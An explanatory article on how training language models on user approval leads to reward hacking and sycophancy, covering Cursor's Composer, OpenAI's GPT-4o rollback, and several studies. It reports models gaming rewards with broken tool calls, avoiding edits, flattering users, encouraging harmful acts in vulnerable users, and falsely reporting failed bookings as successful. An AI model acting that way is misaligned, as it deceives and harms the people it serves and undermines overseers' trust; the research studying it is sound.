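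Another weakness of live tests is that users adapt to the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that if a model suggests easy follow-up tasks, users may give it easier work and have less to complain about. Conversely, if a new version is better only at hard tasks, a test won't detect the improvement until users learn to try such tasks.

Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns −1, an agent with a 20% chance of success on a hard task averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 when it makes a real attempt. A broken tool call avoids this penalty because the example is removed from training. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely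 to fail.

The reward is enough to explain the broken calls, although Cursor describes them as deliberate. Training discouraged genuine attempts at hard tasks but not broken calls, so broken calls became relatively more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting them as failures.

In the other case, Composer asked more and more clarifying questions, and the share of its responses with edits fell sharply. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a risky edit could lower its reward, while asking a question could not. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Cursor noticed the decline in edits in its monitoring data and changed the reward to stabilize the editing rate.

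The same zero reward for doing nothing works well in Tab, where the programmer hasn't asked for anything and making no suggestion is often best. A Composer user has asked for work, so an agent that avoids it has failed. Meta's chatbot had the opposite fault and asked too few questions, because its reward favoured messages that ended a conversation.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. In the two Composer cases it did not, and users' objections alone did not correct the agent. Cursor had to change how it calculated the reward.

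## When does learning from user approval make a model worse?

Cursor could see in its monitoring data that Composer was asking questions instead of editing code. OpenAI had less warning in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT after most of its tests looked good. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

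### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several rewards at once, including rewards for correct, helpful and safe answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

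OpenAI wrote that each of the changes may have contributed, and that the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. It published no experiment that separates the changes, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. In a live trial, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Such trials count thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so if flattery earned a thumbs-up, it raised both the new reward in training and the score in the trial. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and went ahead with the release. It later called this the wrong decision.

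The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against the release.

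OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. By August, according to *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. For GPT-5, it also scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. The *GPT-5 System Card* reports significant progress in reducing sycophancy. None of these accounts specifies how much weight OpenAI now gives thumbs ratings.

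Measuring satisfaction over a longer period may not solve the problem. OpenAI treats users' return after a day, a week or a month as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that people who tried the sycophantic version were more likely to come back daily.

### How a slight bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes a model more agreeable. They start from the usual goal of earning a high reward without moving too far from the original model, π₀. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer y to prompt x with a probability

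π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y)),

where r is the reward and β sets how hard training pushes for it. Agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common if agreeable answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than corrections do.

Suppose that the original model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time. The main reward scores corrections 0.1 higher than agreement, while a reward based on ratings scores agreement 0.2 higher. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the combined advantage of agreement is

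0.2w − 0.1(1 − w) = 0.3w − 0.1,

which is positive when w is above one third. With β at 20, the trained model agrees 3% of the time if the ratings have no weight, 10% if their weight is 0.2, and 40% if it is 0.5. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's real rewards are not public, but they show how a new reward can reverse the effect of training while the main reward still favours the truth.

Increasing the training pressure, β, makes the result worse. If β is 40 and w is 0.5, the model agrees 65% of the time. When β is high, a few agreeable answers with extreme scores can also outweigh a lower average score for agreeable answers. But training can't amplify agreement with a particular false belief if the model never agrees with it. In Shapira and colleagues' computational experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and this bias changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they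 considered.

### Four biases in predicted ratings

A reward model that predicts ratings can introduce errors of its own. *CharacterFlywheel*, a paper from Meta, describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained small models to predict user reactions such as a thumbs-up or a reply within ten minutes. In a small study, these two predictions correlated well with the main reward model, which had learned from trained annotators' comparisons. The researchers still concluded that predicted reactions were unsuitable for direct optimisation because of four biases.

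| Bias | What users do | What the predictor gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed clicks | They ignore a useful clarifying question and click thumbs-up on the final answer | It prefers long answers to questions |
| Flattery at the end | They often click as a chat ends, when messages contain thanks and good wishes | It gives pleasantries credit for the whole chat |
| Uneven rates | They give different shares of positive and negative ratings in, for example, romantic role-play and image generation | It recognises the type of chat instead of judging the answer |
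| Earlier mood | They arrive at the latest answer already pleased or annoyed | It relies on the mood of earlier messages |

The second bias caused the repeated goodbyes of Meta's other chatbot, which learned from "love" reactions. The last two biases should do less direct harm in GRPO, because all the answers it compares share the same type of chat and earlier mood. But a predictor that gets most of its accuracy from the context may be poor at choosing between those answers.

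Version 12 of the researchers' model also failed in production. Their reward model scored it above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. In a live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and for later versions they treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

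The researchers now use predicted reactions only to help rank candidate answers. This is milder, but Shapira and colleagues prove that choosing the highest-scoring of N answers can amplify the same biases. *CharacterFlywheel* doesn't measure the size of each bias or compare versions trained with and without predicted reactions. It also measured success by engagement, so a chatbot that kept people talking by agreeing with them would have counted as an improvement.

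### Treating some users differently

A model can earn good average ratings while harming a minority of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with repeated cycles of KTO on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most gave good ratings for sensible advice, but some easily influenced users gave good ratings for encouraging the harmful act.

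Even when only 2% of users were easily influenced, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while advising everyone else properly. It identified them from descriptions of their character, such as signs that they depended on the chatbot, and still did so when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

A small group of easily influenced users can have this effect because the model can answer them differently from other users. Suppose that encouragement raises the average rating by 0.4 among easily influenced users and lowers it by 0.1 among the rest. Encouraging everyone then raises the overall average only if more than 20% of users are easily influenced, but a model that can identify those users can raise it by encouraging only them, however few they are.

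Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly did not detect the change. When 2% of users were easily influenced, the scores were no different from those of the original model. The test questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the model can't see what each user wants. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to be an empathetic listener, using simulated users' emotional reactions as the reward. They varied the share of simulated users, from 0% to 50%, who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong.

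They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half of the writers to be at fault, and the original model told 34% of that half that they were not. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seekers during training raised this figure by 3 to 4 points. When training included no validation-seekers, the figure stayed at about 34%.

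The trained model could still distinguish between the two groups of writers, but it cleared more people in both, as if it had lowered a single threshold for everyone. Asking the model to say directly if the writer was wrong made no measurable difference. In the runs with validation-seekers, the share of at-fault writers it cleared rose by 11.1 points for posts with that request and by 12.7 points for posts without it.

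When the model could see users' goals during training, the result was close to what Williams and colleagues had found. It cleared at least 96% of writers who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and cleared fewer of the others than the original model did. So hiding personal information from a model prevents it from targeting particular users, but can spread the unwanted behaviour to all users.

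Both experiments used simulated users and small models, though Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study in which training on real evaluators' judgments led models to mislead those evaluators. Zhang and colleagues tested six published models trained for empathy. When writers who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the models cleared them of blame more often than the original versions did. The empathy-trained models also differ from the originals in other ways, so the user mix may not be the cause.

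### A shopping agent that learned every night

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small agents for much longer, through 127 simulated "lives" lasting up to a year. In most lives, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A judge accepted or rejected each attempt. At night, software trained a small set of added weights on the accepted attempts, which Kongsilp calls lessons.

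The agent then took an exam of 50 tasks that it never trained on, with a score from 0 to 100 for how well its purchases matched the requests. It started at about 13. The first experiment compared four judges and an agent without training, in five lives each. (One life of the self-judging agent crashed early.)

| Judge | Evidence | Average exam score on day 14 | Standard deviation between lives |
|---|---|---|---|
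| The true outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63.2 | 0.2 |
| The user's stated verdict | Clear praise or complaint, read without error | 41.6 | 23.1 |
| The agent | Its record of the attempt | 27.0 | 11.9 |
| The agent, with the user's reaction | The same record and the user's words | 23.1 | 17.0 |
| No judge and no training | None | 14.2 | 2.2 |

The self-judging agent had reached 55 on day 7 and lost more than half of that in the following week. Kongsilp also did a year-long run of the agent that received user feedback. It peaked at 52 around day 6, was back near its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. An agent that learned from the true outcome ended at 61. Changing how the added weights learned, including freezing older ones, didn't stop the early decline.

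Training mainly affected a very basic skill, which was buying anything at all. Before training, the agent bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After training on the true outcome, it bought something 99% of the time, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. Agents that collapsed had mostly stopped buying. Wrong lessons did great damage because they could teach the agent to end a task without a purchase. A subtler skill might not decline in the same way.

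Retries also complicate the comparison of judges. When the agent or the user rejected an attempt, the agent could retry it, and it trained on successful retries and on comparisons between the two attempts. Agents that learned from the true outcome had no retries.

### Polite thanks for a failure

Kongsilp next replaced self-judgment with a separate model that interpreted the user's reaction. This model had no access to the purchase and stayed fixed throughout each life, so the agent could not influence its standards. When users reacted plainly, the model's first version kept four of five agents between 34 and 59 on day 14.

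The next experiment used more realistic shoppers, who sometimes gave up politely. In one case the agent bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The second version of the reader gave this reaction the top score, with 92% confidence. On the first night, three of the five agents each learned from between one and three such failures. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, while the other two agents reached 55 and 57.

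Unlike a loop in the two-state model, these agents could not recover from a bad start, because each night's training changed the agent. Once an agent stopped buying, it had only failures to learn from.

The third version of the reader first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. If it was not, the agent did not learn from it. On recorded reactions, this check cut the share of polite give-ups and complaints misread as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. However, this was not an independent test, because one worked example in the reader's instructions closely resembled the give-up that the previous version had misread.

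An untrained agent bought nothing on about 80% of tasks, and the simulated shoppers were set to give up after half of those failures, which makes about 12 give-ups a day. By a rough calculation, the agent would learn from about two of them on the first night at an error rate of 15.8%, but only about one every eight nights at 1.0%. Even at the lower rate, there is a nearly 50% chance that at least one of five agents learns from a give-up on the first night. One of the five did, and its score fell to 0.

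The other four agents scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by agents that learned from the true outcome. Their scores then fell slowly to between 9 and 22 by day 60. At most 10% of their lessons came from failed attempts, but they had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for agents that learned from the true outcome. Clear approval was rare, so they learned from only 10% to 13% of their own successful attempts.

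A scarcity of lessons may not be the whole explanation, because agents in the earlier experiment kept their gains for two weeks with at most seven lessons in total. Kongsilp proposes to test that explanation by limiting an agent that learns from the true outcome to two lessons a day.

### Thanks from customers who couldn't see the result

The last experiment used τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The agent looks up and changes records in a database, and the benchmark checks the final records. The customer, played by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, sees only the conversation.

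The third version of the reader interpreted these customers correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights and clearly thanked it at the end, even though it had failed to do so. A better reader would not have helped, because the customer didn't know anything was wrong.

Kongsilp's figures from before the training show that users' thanks can be badly misleading. In retail conversations, the reader found approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures. In airline conversations, it found approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures. Some airline tasks require the agent to refuse a request, which may explain why users so rarely thanked it for correct work. At these rates, if an agent succeeds at 20% of its tasks, about 68% of approved retail conversations are successes, but only about 5% of approved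 airline conversations are.

Agents with 1.7 billion parameters practised on the airline and the shop for 30 days. Their average exam score fell from 23% to 4% when they learned from customers' reactions, and to 13% when they learned from the true outcome. With only three runs per condition, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was clearest on airline tasks, where the final score was 2% for agents that learned from reactions and 35% for those that learned from the true outcome. Among agents with 0.6 billion parameters, learning from reactions lowered the score less, from 21% to 15%.

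Kongsilp trained no agent with more than 1.7 billion parameters, and larger models may judge their own work better. The users were also simulated, and in the shop Kongsilp decided how often they gave up politely. The experiments therefore show that polite reactions can mislead an agent, but not how often real customers would mislead one.

### Conditions for using approval

These experiments suggest that a developer should train on user approval only if the user can see the outcome, the user's reaction is a clear judgment of that outcome, and some other check keeps failures out of the training data.

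Code completion comes fairly close to meeting the first condition, since the programmer can read a suggestion before accepting it. A customer who can't see a booking record can judge only the agent's manner. For these cases, Kongsilp suggests using later events, such as a returned purchase or a cancelled booking. These events don't reflect politeness and can reveal a fault that was hidden at first. However, they arrive late, and the study didn't test them.

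A user's reaction is a clear verdict only if it is about the result, rather than the agent's effort or the end of the chat. Leaving ambiguous reactions out of training is safest, though the slow decline of the shopping agents suggests that this can have drawbacks.

The third condition is the hardest to meet because a rating doesn't show whether the approval was deserved. A user who wants to hear that a bad decision was right can read an answer that says so and give it a clear thumbs-up. That rating meets the first two conditions but still rewards sycophancy.

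The shopping experiments show how much a few failures can matter. Among the 20 agents that used one of the three readers, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended at 3 or below on day 14. Of the other 13, 12 ended at 28 or above, and the remaining one had never received a lesson. Across 97 lives of 14 days, agents with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation overstates the effect of bad lessons, because an agent that has already collapsed can supply only failures.

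When a task has a definite outcome, tests or database checks can keep failures out of the training data, but the checks available for advice and conversation are weaker. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced harmful behaviour but didn't reliably stop it. In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user's knowledge, and a chatbot trained on user ratings learned to report that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. Adding general safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it raised the model's scores on standard safety tests, which made the remaining harm harder to notice.

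Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction that lowers the reward for agreement just enough that training can't make the model more sycophantic than it was originally. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible. The method requires a way to identify false beliefs and agreement with them, which is much easier for arithmetic than for family disputes. Zhang and colleagues tried penalizing the model for siding with users, but the effect varied from run to run. They recommend that developers check how many of the users they train on reward the model for validating them, and test whether the finished model tells people they are wrong when they ask it to.

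Meeting all three conditions doesn't guarantee improvement. In the customer-service experiment, every lesson chosen using the true outcome was a success, but about three quarters came from airline tasks, where the small models succeeded most often. The 1.7-billion-parameter agents rose from 28% to 35% on those tasks and fell from 32% to 10% on phone-company tasks, which they never practised. Kongsilp suggests balancing the lessons across skills but hasn't yet tested whether that would prevent the loss.
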